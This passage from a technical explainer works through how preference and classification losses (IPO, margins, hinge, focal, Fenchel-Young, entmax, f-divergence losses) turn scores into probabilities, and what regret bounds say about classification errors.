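All six losses favour the right response. The scores from the first five determine the 70% exactly, but applying the sigmoid recovers it only from the first. The size of a score also means little by itself, because halving τ doubles the IPO score without any change in the annotators' preferences. Tang and colleagues write IPO as (βρ − 1)², where ρ is the same difference of log-ratios. With β = 2τ, this is the same loss up to a constant factor, and the minimiser βρ is 0.4, as in the squared-loss row.

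Losses other than the logistic loss can also have a sigmoid reading. According to *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023), the slope of any consistent margin loss is the slope of a log-likelihood times an even function (one with the same value at v and −v). The even function cancels out of the reading formula. For example, the slope of the Brier loss on a sigmoid output is the logistic slope times 2σ(v)σ(−v), so the sigmoid still gives the right probability.

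The formula also implies that the readings at v and −v add up to one, so a score difference of zero always means 50%. This suits preference pairs, where the order of the two responses is arbitrary. It doesn't suit a classifier whose two kinds of error have different costs, and for that case Reid and Williamson give a more general version,

p = λ₀′(v) / (λ₀′(v) − λ₁′(v)).

In the earlier example, where a developer doubles the log loss on positive cases, the general formula becomes σ(v)/(σ(v) + 2σ(−v)), which converts the distorted output of 82% back to the true 70%.

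#### Where the squared losses stop working

The squared losses have a valid link only over a limited range of scores. The range is −1 to 1 for (1 − v)² and −1/(2τ) to 1/(2τ) for IPO, which is −5 to 5 at τ = 0.1. Outside these ranges, the link formula gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

A fitted model can produce score differences outside the range, even though the minimiser for a single pair never does. Suppose the earlier chain also includes a response D that loses to C 70% of the time, and annotators again compared only neighbours. The squared loss fits these data perfectly with a score difference of 0.4 between each pair of neighbours. The difference between A and D is then 1.2, which the formula converts to a 110% chance that A beats D.

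Buja and colleagues warn that squared error with a linear link often produces estimates outside the interval from 0 to 1, and they recommend a link such as the log-odds instead. With the log-odds link, however, squared error is no longer convex in the score, as the Savage loss shows. Another option on Tang and colleagues' list is the truncated squared loss, which is (1 − v)² up to v = 1 and zero afterwards. It converts scores inside the range to the same probabilities as squared error does, and every larger score to 100%. A against D therefore gets 100%, which is a valid probability but hardly a believable one.

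#### Why the hinge loss has no reading

The slope of the hinge loss is −1 when v is below 1 and 0 when v is above 1. For v strictly between −1 and 1, the two slopes in the formula are equal, so the reading is 50%. For v above 1, the reading is 100%. Every probability between 50% and 100% corresponds to v = 1, where the loss has a corner and no single slope. The hinge loss therefore gives a 70% pair and a 90% pair the same score.

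For v between −1 and 1, substituting v = 2p − 1 turns the hinge loss, 1 − v, into 2(1 − p). This is twice the absolute error, which is improper, as the previous section showed. Buja and colleagues make the same connection and conclude that support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, seem to be the only case that truly bypasses probabilities. Models trained with most other common classification losses estimate a probability before making a decision.

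### What a margin does to the probability

A margin γ is a constant that the loss subtracts from the winner's lead, so the model must separate the responses' scores further to achieve the same loss. Developers use margins partly to obtain guarantees about rankings. If v is the first response's lead over the second, the logistic loss with a margin is log(1 + e^(γ−v)) when the first response wins and log(1 + e^(γ+v)) when it loses.

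A margin of 1 raises a positive score difference by an amount that depends on how much the annotators agree.

| True preference probability | Minimiser without margin | Minimiser with γ = 1 | Sigmoid of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.732 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.847 | 1.431 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 3.098 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 5.586 | 0.996 |

The margin applies to whichever response won. On the 70% pair, it pushes the score difference up for seven labels in ten and down for the other three, so the difference rises by only 0.58. When nearly all labels agree, the increase is almost the whole margin.

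Subtracting the margin before applying the sigmoid is therefore no cure. On the 70% pair it gives σ(0.431), or 61%, which errs in the other direction. The correct reading is the one in the first table,

p = σ(γ + v) / (σ(γ + v) + σ(γ − v)),

which gives 70% at v = 1.431. A developer who knows γ can thus recover the probability exactly. If γ varies from pair to pair, the conversion has to use the value for each pair.

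Zhou and colleagues say that their theory covers margins, and their choice model suggests another interpretation of these scores. In that model, the two responses' probabilities of being chosen can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the annotator declines to choose. The probabilities σ(v − γ) and σ(−v − γ) satisfy this condition. At v = 1.431 and γ = 1 they are 61% and 8%, which leaves 31% for no choice. This interpretation doesn't fit data in which every annotator had to choose, because it implies that the first response wins 88% of the choices made, while the labels split 70 to 30.

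A margin also changes how much weight the loss gives to errors at different probabilities. Converting the logistic loss with γ = 1 into its underlying proper loss gives a weight of about 10.9 at the threshold 0.5, compared with 4 for the log loss. At 0.99 the two weights are nearly the same, about 103 and 101. When a model cannot match every preference probability, training with a margin therefore puts relatively more emphasis on fitting those near 0.5.

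Reid and Williamson discuss the family log(1 + e^(α(1−v)))/α, which approaches the hinge loss as α grows. Apart from the division by α, it is the logistic loss with margin α applied to the score αv. With α = 10, the minimiser is 1.03 for a 70% pair and 1.21 for a 90% pair. With α = 100, the minimisers are 1.003 and 1.021. The reading formula still works for every finite α, but the minimisers for different probabilities get closer together as α grows, and ordinary fitting error will eventually exceed the gaps between them.

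### Focal loss: the right class with the wrong probability

The focal loss raises the same problem for classifiers. Researchers in computer vision introduced it in 2017 for detecting objects in images, and it has since spread to medical diagnosis, speech and language processing. If q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − q)^k log q,

where k is zero or more. With k = 0 it is the log loss. With k = 2, an example whose correct class already has 90% contributes only a hundredth of its log loss, so training concentrates on examples the classifier finds hard.

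The extra factor reduces the loss on confident correct predictions far more than on confident mistakes, which reduces the benefit of confident predictions. When the true probability of a positive label is 70%, the output that minimises the expected focal loss with k = 2 is about 58%. When the true probability is 90%, that output is about 69%. An output of 70% corresponds to a true probability of about 91%.

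Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the minimiser of focal loss always picks the most likely class, but that the loss isn't strictly proper for any k above zero. With two classes, the output is always too close to 50% unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. With many classes, it can also be too confident when no class has a high probability. They found cases of this with as few as five classes and very small k.

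They also derive the correction. For each class with output q, compute

h(q) = q / ((1 − q)^k − k(1 − q)^(k−1) q log q),

and divide each result by the sum over all classes. This recovers the true probabilities from the minimiser. It leaves the order of the classes unchanged and has no parameters to fit. For two classes, it is the reading formula applied to the focal loss of a sigmoid output. The binary focal loss is thus a composite loss whose correct inverse link differs from the sigmoid that produced the output.

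Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the correction on small networks trained on an artificial three-class problem whose true probabilities were known. Networks trained with the focal loss and the log loss made about as many classification errors as each other, but the focal outputs were too low for the most likely class, especially with k = 5. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fitted constant, left a large gap between the outputs and the true probabilities, while the correction nearly eliminated the gap.

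Results on real images were less consistent. The researchers trained networks of 8 to 110 layers on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). They grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The correction reduced this gap substantially in most settings, including networks trained with label smoothing, which softens the labels slightly. But it increased the gap for the 110-layer network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

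The correction assumes that training has reached the minimiser of the expected loss. A large network can instead fit the individual labels, which are all 0 or 1, and become overconfident. The focal loss makes the network less confident, so the two errors may partly cancel, in which case correcting only the focal loss's error can make calibration worse. The best values of k on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The best k was 0 for the 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, and it rose to 3 when the largest network had only a tenth of the data. Partial cancellation may also explain why other researchers had found that focal loss improves calibration. In further tests on 30 datasets, however, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the uncorrected focal loss did worse than the log loss on most, and that the correction brought it roughly level.

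## Fenchel-Young losses: building a loss from a regulariser

The focal loss gives wrong probabilities because the usual sigmoid or softmax is not the conversion from scores to probabilities that the loss requires. A Fenchel-Young loss avoids this mismatch by deriving both the loss and the conversion from one convex function, the regulariser Ω. The construction works for any number of classes and for outputs such as rankings. *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) worked out its properties for classification.

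### The convex conjugate

Suppose a workshop sells its product at a price of θ per unit, and making p units costs Ω(p). Its highest possible profit at that price is

Ω*(θ) = max over p of [θp − Ω(p)].

Ω*, the convex conjugate of Ω, gives the workshop's highest possible profit at each price θ. If making p units costs Ω(p) = p²/2, the profit θp − p²/2 is highest at p = θ, so Ω*(θ) = θ²/2. At a price of 0.8, the workshop does best by making 0.8 units, for a profit of 0.32.

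Making any other quantity y gives a lower profit. At a price of 0.8, making one unit gives a profit of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is 0.02 below the maximum. This shortfall, Ω*(θ) + Ω(y) − θy, is the Fenchel-Young loss. Here it equals (y − θ)²/2, half the squared error.

If the workshop can make at most one unit, the best quantity stays at 1 for every price above 1. A limit like this lets some Fenchel-Young losses produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

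### From scores to a prediction and a loss

In a classifier, the prices are the scores θ of the classes and the quantities are their probabilities p. The inner product ⟨θ, p⟩ is the sum of θᵢpᵢ, the average score of a class drawn from p. Without a regulariser, the best p would put everything on the class with the highest score. The regulariser makes concentrated predictions costly, so the prediction

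ŷ(θ) = the p that maximises ⟨θ, p⟩ − Ω(p)

is a compromise between a high average score and a spread-out distribution. The loss is

L(θ; y) = Ω*(θ) + Ω(y) − ⟨θ, y⟩,

where y is the label written as probabilities. It is (1, 0, 0) if class 1 is correct, and it can also be a set of annotator shares such as (0.7, 0.3). Machine learning usually applies regularisers to a model's parameters, but this one applies to its output.

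Suppose a model gives three classes the scores θ = (1, 0.5, −1), and class 1 is correct. If the regulariser Ω is the negative of Shannon's entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the model predicts the distribution p that maximises Σ θᵢpᵢ − Ω(p). The derivative of this objective with respect to pᵢ is θᵢ − log pᵢ − 1. At the maximum it must be the same for every class, so pᵢ is proportional to e^(θᵢ). This is the softmax function, which here gives p = (0.574, 0.348, 0.078). The maximum value of the objective is the conjugate, Ω*(θ) = log(e¹ + e^0.5 + e^(−1)) = 1.555. The Fenchel-Young loss is this value plus Ω of the correct label, minus the correct class's score. Ω is zero when all the probability is on one class, so the loss is 1.555 − 1 = 0.555, which equals the log loss, −log 0.574.

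Now let Ω be half the squared norm, ½(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²). Its derivative with respect to pᵢ is pᵢ, so every class with a positive probability has pᵢ = θᵢ − τ for some common threshold τ. A class whose score is below τ gets zero. If only the first two classes have positive probability, (1 − τ) + (0.5 − τ) = 1 gives τ = 0.25. The third score is below this threshold, so the prediction is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced this mapping from scores to probabilities in 2016 as sparsemax. The conjugate here is 0.875 − 0.3125 = 0.5625, and the loss is 0.5625 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.0625.

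The table adds two more regularisers, and it also shows the loss if class 3 had been correct.

| Regulariser | Prediction | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 3 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy (softmax) | (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) | 0.555 | 2.555 |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, α = 1.5 (entmax) | (0.674, 0.326, 0) | 0.184 | 2.184 |
| Half the squared norm (sparsemax) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.0625 | 2.0625 |
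| None (perceptron) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The smaller losses further down the first loss column do not mean that those predictions are better, because each regulariser sets its own scale.

The loss also depends on which predictions are allowed. With half the squared norm as the regulariser and no restriction on p, the prediction is the score vector itself and the loss is half the squared error, which is 0.625 in the example. Requiring each pᵢ to lie between 0 and 1, without requiring them to sum to one, gives one-against-rest losses. Blondel and colleagues use this constraint to derive the version with a separate logistic loss for each class.

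### Why the construction works

The loss is never negative. The label y is one of the candidates in the maximisation that defines Ω*(θ), so Ω*(θ) is at least ⟨θ, y⟩ − Ω(y). This is the Fenchel-Young inequality, after which the losses are named. The two sides are equal only if y attains the maximum. If Ω is strictly convex, the maximiser is unique, so the loss is zero exactly when the prediction equals the label.

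The loss is also convex in the scores. For any fixed p, the expression ⟨θ, p⟩ − Ω(p) is linear in θ apart from a constant. The maximum of these expressions over p is convex, and subtracting the linear term ⟨θ, y⟩ keeps it convex. Blondel and colleagues point out that neither argument requires Ω to be convex.

If Ω is strictly convex, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the prediction minus the target, ŷ(θ) − y. When p is fixed at its best value for the current scores, ⟨θ, p⟩ − Ω(p) is a plane in θ that touches Ω* at those scores and never rises above it. Strict convexity makes Ω* smooth, so its slope there equals the plane's slope p, which is the prediction ŷ(θ). Subtracting y, the slope of ⟨θ, y⟩, gives the gradient of the loss.

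In the example, the gradient is (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078) for softmax and (−0.25, 0.25, 0) for sparsemax. A gradient descent step on either loss raises the score of class 1 and lowers the score of class 2. With softmax, the step also lowers the score of class 3, while sparsemax leaves that score unchanged because it already gives class 3 probability zero.

If the labels vary and η is the vector of their true probabilities, the average gradient is ŷ(θ) − η, which is zero exactly when the prediction equals η. With a strictly convex Ω, minimising the average loss therefore recovers the true probabilities, provided that the model can produce suitable scores. Training on each annotator's label separately gives the same average gradient as training on the annotators' shares as a soft label. For the 70% pair, both give ŷ(θ) − (0.7, 0.3).

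### The same loss as a proper loss's regret

Any strictly concave generalised entropy H defines a strictly proper loss through its tangents. Setting Ω = −H gives a Fenchel-Young loss, and the two are closely related. Take two outcomes and a stated probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Its canonical score is v = −H′(p), or Ω′(p). At this score, vp − Ω(p) has slope zero in p, so p is the maximiser and Ω*(v) = vp − Ω(p). Substituting this into the Fenchel-Young loss gives

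L(v; η) = vp − Ω(p) + Ω(η) − vη = H(p) + (η − p)H′(p) − H(η).

The right-hand side is the regret of the proper loss, so a Fenchel-Young loss is that regret written as a function of the canonical score instead of the probability.

The equality can fail for scores that do not correspond to any p under the canonical link. The Brier loss's canonical link, for example, produces only scores from −1 to 1. The Fenchel-Young loss accepts every score, and outside that range it can be larger than the regret of the resulting prediction. Blondel and colleagues prove that, under conditions sparsemax satisfies, the loss is never smaller than the regret. Half the squared distance between the label and the sparsemax output is not convex in the scores, and they describe the sparsemax loss as a convex upper bound on it.

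Every strictly proper loss thus has a Fenchel-Young counterpart, but many ways of applying proper losses to scores fall outside the family. The Brier loss on a sigmoid output falls outside because it isn't convex. Boosting's exponential loss is convex, but its slope is about −20 at v = −3, whereas the slope of a Fenchel-Young loss is the difference between a probability and a label, which can't go below −1. The error count is also excluded because it jumps at zero.

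Blondel and colleagues include the hinge loss in their table, but with a regulariser that depends on which class is correct. The logistic loss with a margin γ also has such a regulariser, which is the usual one minus γ times the probability of the wrong classes. In both cases the prediction inside the loss changes with the label, so the averaging argument no longer applies. This is why the hinge loss cannot give probabilities, and why the logistic loss with a margin needs a conversion other than the sigmoid.

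### Entmax, exact zeros and separation margins

Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero. Blondel and colleagues consider this undesirable in some applications, because a distribution with a few nonzero entries is easier to interpret and cheaper to compute with. Sparsemax gives exact zeros, and entmax is a family that runs between the two. Its regulariser is the negative of an entropy that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988,

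Ω(p) = (sum of pᵢ^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the negative Shannon entropy. At α = 2 it is half the squared norm, apart from a constant that cancels out of the loss. For values of α above 1, the prediction is

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)θᵢ − τ)^(1/(α−1)),

where τ again makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = 1.5 this is the square of θᵢ/2 − τ, or zero if that difference is negative. For the scores (1, 0.5, −1), τ is −0.321, which gives (0.674, 0.326, 0).

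Exact zeros are closely connected with the separation margin. A loss has a separation margin of m if it is zero whenever the correct class scores at least m more than every other class. The shape of the regulariser determines this margin, so there is no need to subtract a constant such as γ. A Fenchel-Young loss with a strictly convex regulariser is zero only when the prediction matches the label, so it can have a finite margin only if some finite scores give one class a probability of exactly 1 and the others exactly 0. Softmax never does this, so its loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows.

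With two outcomes, the margin is Ω′(1), the score at which the prediction reaches 100%. If the regulariser treats the two outcomes alike, this equals the area under the weight function w = Ω″ between decision thresholds of one half and one. The Brier weight is 2 everywhere, so the area is 1. The log loss's weight, 1/(c(1 − c)), rises so steeply near one that the area is infinite. For entmax with α = 1.5, the weight is 1/√c + 1/√(1 − c) and the area is 2. In general, the entmax margin is 1/(α − 1) for any number of classes.

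Entmax with α = 1.5 falls between the log loss and the Brier loss in how heavily it weights extreme thresholds. The log loss puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.99 as on 0.5, entmax puts about four times as much, and the Brier loss weights the two equally.

### When an event with zero probability occurs

If class 3 is correct in the example, the log loss is infinite, because the sparsemax prediction gives that class zero probability. The sparsemax loss is 2.0625, which is the sum of half the squared distance between the label and the prediction (0.8125) and how far the score of class 3 fell below the threshold τ (1.25).

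That second part lets training correct the mistake. If we trained on the squared distance alone, a small change in the score of class 3 would leave the prediction at (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the gradient for that score would be zero and training could not raise it directly. The gradient of the sparsemax loss is (0.75, 0.25, −1), and the −1 raises the score of class 3 as strongly as this loss can.

Two models that state the same probability can have different Fenchel-Young losses. With two outcomes, the sparsemax model gives an event a probability of zero at any score of −1 or below. If the event happens once in a hundred cases, the regret at −1 is only 0.0001, the same as the Brier regret for stating 0%. At −2 the stated probability is still 0%, but the regret is 0.0101, about a hundred times as much. The loss therefore penalises scores far below −1 unless the event never happens.

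These penalties are finite during training, but they may not be when the probabilities are used later. Perplexity, a standard measure for language models, is based on the log loss, so it becomes infinite if even one word that was given zero probability appears. Similarly, when probabilities are multiplied along a sequence, a single zero makes the probability of the whole sequence zero. An exact zero is wrong for an event that is rare but possible, and it can't be corrected from the output alone because the output no longer contains the event's score.

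### Two responses: a preference loss

For a pair of responses, set the scores to (v, 0), where v is the score difference. The loss depends on v alone. The negative Shannon entropy gives log(1 + e^(−v)) when the first response wins, the logistic loss that fits the Bradley-Terry model. Half the squared norm gives the stated probability (1 + v)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, and the loss

- 0 if v ≥ 1
- (1 − v)²/4 if v is between −1 and 1
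- −v if v ≤ −1.

Between −1 and 1, this is the Brier loss with its linear link. The identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss, multiplied by τ/2 (where τ is IPO's own constant), is also a Fenchel-Young loss. Its regulariser is the quadratic (p − ½)²/(2τ) with no limits on p, so IPO scores can correspond to probabilities above 100%. Restricting p to between 0 and 1 would remove those probabilities and keep the loss convex.

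The choice of regulariser, like the choice of link, matters for pairs that nobody compared. The table adds entmax to the earlier comparison on the chain A, B, C, D, where each response beats the next 70% of the time.

| Regulariser | Score difference for 70% | A beats C | A beats D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | 0.847 | 84% | 93% |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, α = 1.5 | 0.578 | 87% | 98% |
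| Half the squared norm | 0.4 | 90% | 100% |

Entmax gives D a 2% chance of beating A, while the squared norm gives it none. For matters of taste, this is an argument for the logistic loss or an α close to 1. Exact zeros look more useful when there are many options and most are plainly wrong, as when predicting the next word in a sentence.

Removing the regulariser altogether is worse. The loss on a pair is then max(0, −v) when the first response wins. On the 70% pair, its expected value is 0.3v for positive v and 0.7|v| for negative v, so it is lowest at v = 0. Because annotators disagree, minimising the loss makes the two scores equal, and they no longer show which response is better.

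This unregularised loss can still be used to learn what people want from their choices. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, study an observer who watches an agent choose from a different set of options each round and tries to infer how the agent values the options' features. A common measure of fit is how much better the best available option is than the chosen one under the inferred values. They show that this is the Fenchel-Young loss whose regulariser is zero on the available options and infinite elsewhere. The loss is zero when all the inferred values are zero, so researchers usually exclude that solution.

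Sakaue and colleagues add a second loss, the true value that the agent would give up by following the observer's recommendation. Over T rounds, the sum of the two losses grows no faster than the square root of T. If the agent always chooses the best option, and a gap Δ separates it from the rest, the sum stays below a bound of order 1/Δ² however many rounds there are. When annotators disagree, the assumption behind the second bound fails, because no single set of values makes all their choices optimal.

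### Rankings of several responses

Annotators sometimes rank a whole list of responses. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on, each time with softmax probabilities. With scores (1, 0.5, −1), the ranking 1, 2, 3 has probability 0.574 × 0.818 = 0.469. The second factor is σ(1.5) because only responses 2 and 3 are left.

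The negative logarithm of this product is a sum of softmax losses, 0.555 + 0.201 = 0.756. Each term is convex and its gradient is prediction minus target, so the sum is convex and its gradient is the sum of those differences. With two responses, the sum reduces to the logistic loss on a pair.

Under softmax, the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is on the list. Replacing softmax with sparsemax at every stage would lose this useful property. Under sparsemax, scores of 1 and 0.5 give odds of 3 to 1 when the two responses are alone, but adding a third response with a score of 0.4 changes the prediction to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the odds to 3.5 to 1. Scores fitted to pairs would then give different odds on longer lists.

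Another approach treats the ranking as a single object. The best of three responses gets 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1, so a ranking becomes a vector such as (3, 2, 1). The allowed predictions are all the averages of such vectors. Without a regulariser, the prediction that maximises ⟨θ, p⟩ sorts the responses by score. With half the squared norm as the regulariser, the prediction is the allowed vector closest to the scores. For the scores (1, 0.5, −1) this is (2.75, 2.25, 1), which keeps the responses in the same order but gives the first two nearly the same number of points.

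If the annotator's ranking is 1, 2, 3, the gradient is (−0.25, 0.25, 0) and the loss is 0.0625. The computation needs little more than sorting, whereas a softmax over complete rankings would have to handle six rankings for three responses and about 3.6 million for ten.

The two ranking losses recover different quantities when annotators disagree. By the averaging argument, minimising the second loss makes the prediction for each response equal to its average points, which is one plus the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the others. This average is well defined even when preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example with A, B and C, where every response averages 2 points. But a developer who needs pairwise probabilities can't get them from this loss, because the averages don't determine how often A beats B.

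### Losses from f-divergences

Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, extend the choice of regularisers to f-divergences. An f-divergence measures how far a distribution p is from a reference q by summing qⱼ f(pⱼ/qⱼ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Using it as Ω makes the prediction a compromise between high scores and closeness to q. When all entries of q are 1, the KL divergence gives softmax, the chi-square divergence gives sparsemax and the α-divergences give entmax. The Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger divergences give losses that the researchers believe are new.

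The reference q can encode prior knowledge. With the KL divergence, the prediction is proportional to qⱼe^(θⱼ), so a model with equal scores for all classes predicts q. In a preference model, for example, a developer could set q to (0.6, 0.4) when the first response is longer and longer responses win 60% of the time. A score difference of 0.44 would then be enough for the 70% pair, because the prior already favours the first response.

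Roulet and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has the same form. The rewards are the scores, the reference model is q and the penalty is the regulariser. A chi-square penalty, unlike the usual KL penalty, can give poorly rewarded responses a probability of exactly zero.

Most of these predictions have no simple formula, but each depends on one unknown number, a threshold like τ. Roulet and colleagues find the threshold by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it. In their timing test on a small image network, this took about as long as the standard softmax.

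The comparison of the losses covered several tasks. The first was classifying photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, with a standard 50-layer network. The other language task in the table below is next-word prediction by a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on web text.

| Divergence | ImageNet accuracy | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
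| KL (ordinary log loss) | 76.87% | 48.66% |
| α-divergence, α = 1.5 | 77.56% | 48.70% |
| Chi-square | 76.06% | 46.75% |
| Squared Hellinger | 72.81% | not reported |
| Jensen-Shannon | 72.24% | not reported |

The gain on ImageNet came without retuning any other setting, and accuracy peaked near α = 1.5 among eleven values between 1 and 2. The gain in next-token prediction is only 0.04 percentage points, which is effectively a tie. Learning q from the data did not help there either.

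Roulet and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 250 million parameters to summarise news articles. They trained it once on reference summaries and once by distillation, which uses a larger model's next-word probabilities as soft labels. In both settings, the chi-square and α = 1.5 losses beat the log loss on ROUGE-2, which measures how much a summary's word pairs overlap with those of a reference summary. The starting model had been trained with the log loss, so a developer can apparently switch losses when fine-tuning.

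None of these tasks uses preference pairs. Roulet and colleagues say that the two-option version of their losses can rank pairs, by analogy with the Bradley-Terry model, but they don't test this. Accuracy and ROUGE-2 don't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, so the results give little evidence about which loss would produce a better-calibrated reward model.

Generalised Fenchel-Young losses extend the construction by replacing the inner product ⟨θ, p⟩ with another function of the scores and the output, which can be a neural network. This lets a model represent interactions, such as two labels that tend to occur together. The loss is still non-negative by the same argument, but it may not be convex in the scores. Convolutional Fenchel-Young losses instead modify the regulariser to obtain stronger guarantees about classification errors.

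One of Roulet and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the theory. A model trained with an f-divergence loss should need the matching conversion from scores to probabilities, yet the summarisers scored nearly the same when they generated text with the ordinary softmax instead. Moderate changes in word probabilities may have little effect on summary quality. The substitution matters more in a preference model if its users want probabilities. With α = 1.5, the correct score difference for the 70% pair is 0.578, which an ordinary sigmoid would convert to 64%.

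## Classification calibration: when a low surrogate loss means few errors

Applying a sigmoid to the wrong kind of score may turn a probability of 70% into 64%, but the predicted winner is the same. A developer who only needs a model to pick winners can tolerate this distortion, and can even use losses whose scores can't be read as probabilities. The developer then needs to know whether a low loss guarantees few errors.

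The loss must at least be classification-calibrated. This means that whenever η is not one half, the lowest expected loss among scores that tie or pick the wrong winner is higher than H(η), the lowest expected loss that any scores can achieve on the pair.

### A test at a single point

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex margin loss φ is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at v = 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

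This follows from the slope of the expected loss ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v), which is (2η − 1)φ′(0) at v = 0. For the 70% pair the slope is 0.4φ′(0), which is negative because φ′(0) is negative, so moving v slightly towards the right answer lowers the expected loss. Since the expected loss is convex, it is higher than φ(0) for every negative v. A tie or a wrong answer therefore gives an expected loss of at least φ(0), and some positive v gives a lower one.

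The logistic, exponential and squared losses all pass the test, with or without a margin. The hinge loss also passes, because its corner is at v = 1 rather than v = 0. Moving the corner to zero gives max(0, −v), the loss without a regulariser, which fails the test and produces ties whenever annotators disagree.

A corner at zero breaks calibration even when the loss is strictly convex. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2v) for v ≤ 0 and e^(−v) for v > 0. Just to the right of zero, the expected loss has slope 2 − 3η, which is negative only if η is above two thirds. Minimizing the expected loss therefore gives the 70% pair a score difference of about 0.05 but leaves a 60% pair tied.

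The test doesn't apply to nonconvex losses, but they can still be calibrated. For example, the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(v), is calibrated, and its expected value keeps falling as v moves further in the direction of the more likely class, without ever reaching a minimum.

### How many errors a given regret allows

Calibration describes the minimiser, and training usually stops a little short of it. Bartlett and colleagues' main theorem covers that case too. If R is the error regret, meaning the model's error rate minus the lowest attainable one, then

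ψ(R) ≤ surrogate regret, where ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

for a convex, classification-calibrated loss.

On the 70% pair, picking the wrong winner raises the expected error from 0.3 to 0.7, an error regret of 0.4. A wrong pick also means v is zero or negative, so the surrogate regret is at least φ(0) − H(0.7). This is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the hinge loss and 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 for the logistic loss. The function ψ gives this minimum surrogate regret for each error regret. Because ψ is convex, its value at the average error regret is at most the average of its values on the separate pairs, so the bound also holds for the average regrets over a whole population.

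| Loss | ψ(θ) | Least surrogate regret for misjudging the 70% pair | Largest error regret if surrogate regret is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.400 | 0.005 |
| Squared | θ² | 0.160 | 0.071 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Logistic | log 2 minus the entropy at (1 + θ)/2 | 0.082 | 0.100 |

Error regret is therefore at most the hinge regret. For the logistic loss, a regret of r limits error regret to √(2r), so a logistic regret of 0.005 allows an error regret of up to 0.1, or ten extra errors per hundred pairs. *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (2012) quotes a looser bound of 4√r for the logistic loss, which would allow 0.28.

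The figure of 0.1 is close to what can happen. Suppose every pair has η = 0.55, and a model scores the less popular response slightly higher in each pair. The model is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%, yet its logistic regret is only 0.00501. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no bound tighter than ψ can hold for all data.

They also show that the bound improves when few pairs are close to an even split. If every pair were at least as lopsided as 60/40, a logistic regret of r would limit the error regret to about 10r, which is 0.05 when r is 0.005 and 0.005 when r is 0.0005. Preference data probably contain too many nearly even pairs for this to help much.

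A hinge regret of 0.005 may be harder to reach than the same regret under the other losses, so the hinge row's advantage may be smaller than it looks. A model that gives the 70% pair a score difference of 0.85 picks the right winner and has practically zero logistic regret, but its hinge regret is 0.06. Regret is also hard to measure. If all pairs have η = 0.7, a developer who sees an average logistic loss of 0.616 can't tell that 0.611 of it comes from disagreement among annotators.

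### What a proper loss adds

The logistic loss has a weaker bound, but a low logistic regret also guarantees accurate probabilities. The regret is the KL divergence between the true probability η and the predicted probability p, which is at least 2(η − p)² by Pinsker's inequality. If the average regret is 0.005, the average squared error of the probabilities is at most 0.0025, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

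The bound √(2r) follows from this. A model picks the wrong winner only if p and η are on opposite sides of one half, and its error regret, 2|η − ½|, is then at most 2|η − p|. The average of |η − p| is at most 0.05, so the average error regret is at most 0.1, as before.

The same reasoning works for any other cutoff c. With the costs from the earlier threshold example, a decision on the wrong side of c adds |η − c| to the expected cost, and this increase again can't exceed |η − p|. A logistic regret of 0.005 therefore keeps the average extra cost below 0.05 at every cutoff. The hinge bound covers only the cutoff of one half.

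A low average regret does not guarantee an accurate probability for every pair. A model could predict 25% instead of 75% on about 0.9% of pairs, predict the exact probability on all the others, and still have an average regret of 0.005.

### Smooth losses and losses with corners

The linear bound for the hinge loss and the square-root bound for the logistic loss are examples of a general pattern. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) studies tasks with finitely many possible predictions. It proves that every convex loss made of straight pieces has a linear regret bound if it is consistent for the task, meaning that driving its regret to zero also drives the task's regret to zero. It also proves that the regret bound can't be better than a square root if the loss is smooth (no sudden changes of slope) and locally strongly convex (at least some minimum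 curvature around each point).

The square root comes from how the logistic loss behaves on pairs near 50%. As η approaches one half, the logistic minimiser approaches zero. On a 55% pair it is 0.2, and the expected loss there is 0.005 lower than at a tie. Halving the distance from 50% halves the number of excess errors but cuts this drop in loss to a quarter. The hinge minimiser stays at 1 however close the pair is to 50%, so halving the distance only halves the drop in hinge loss.

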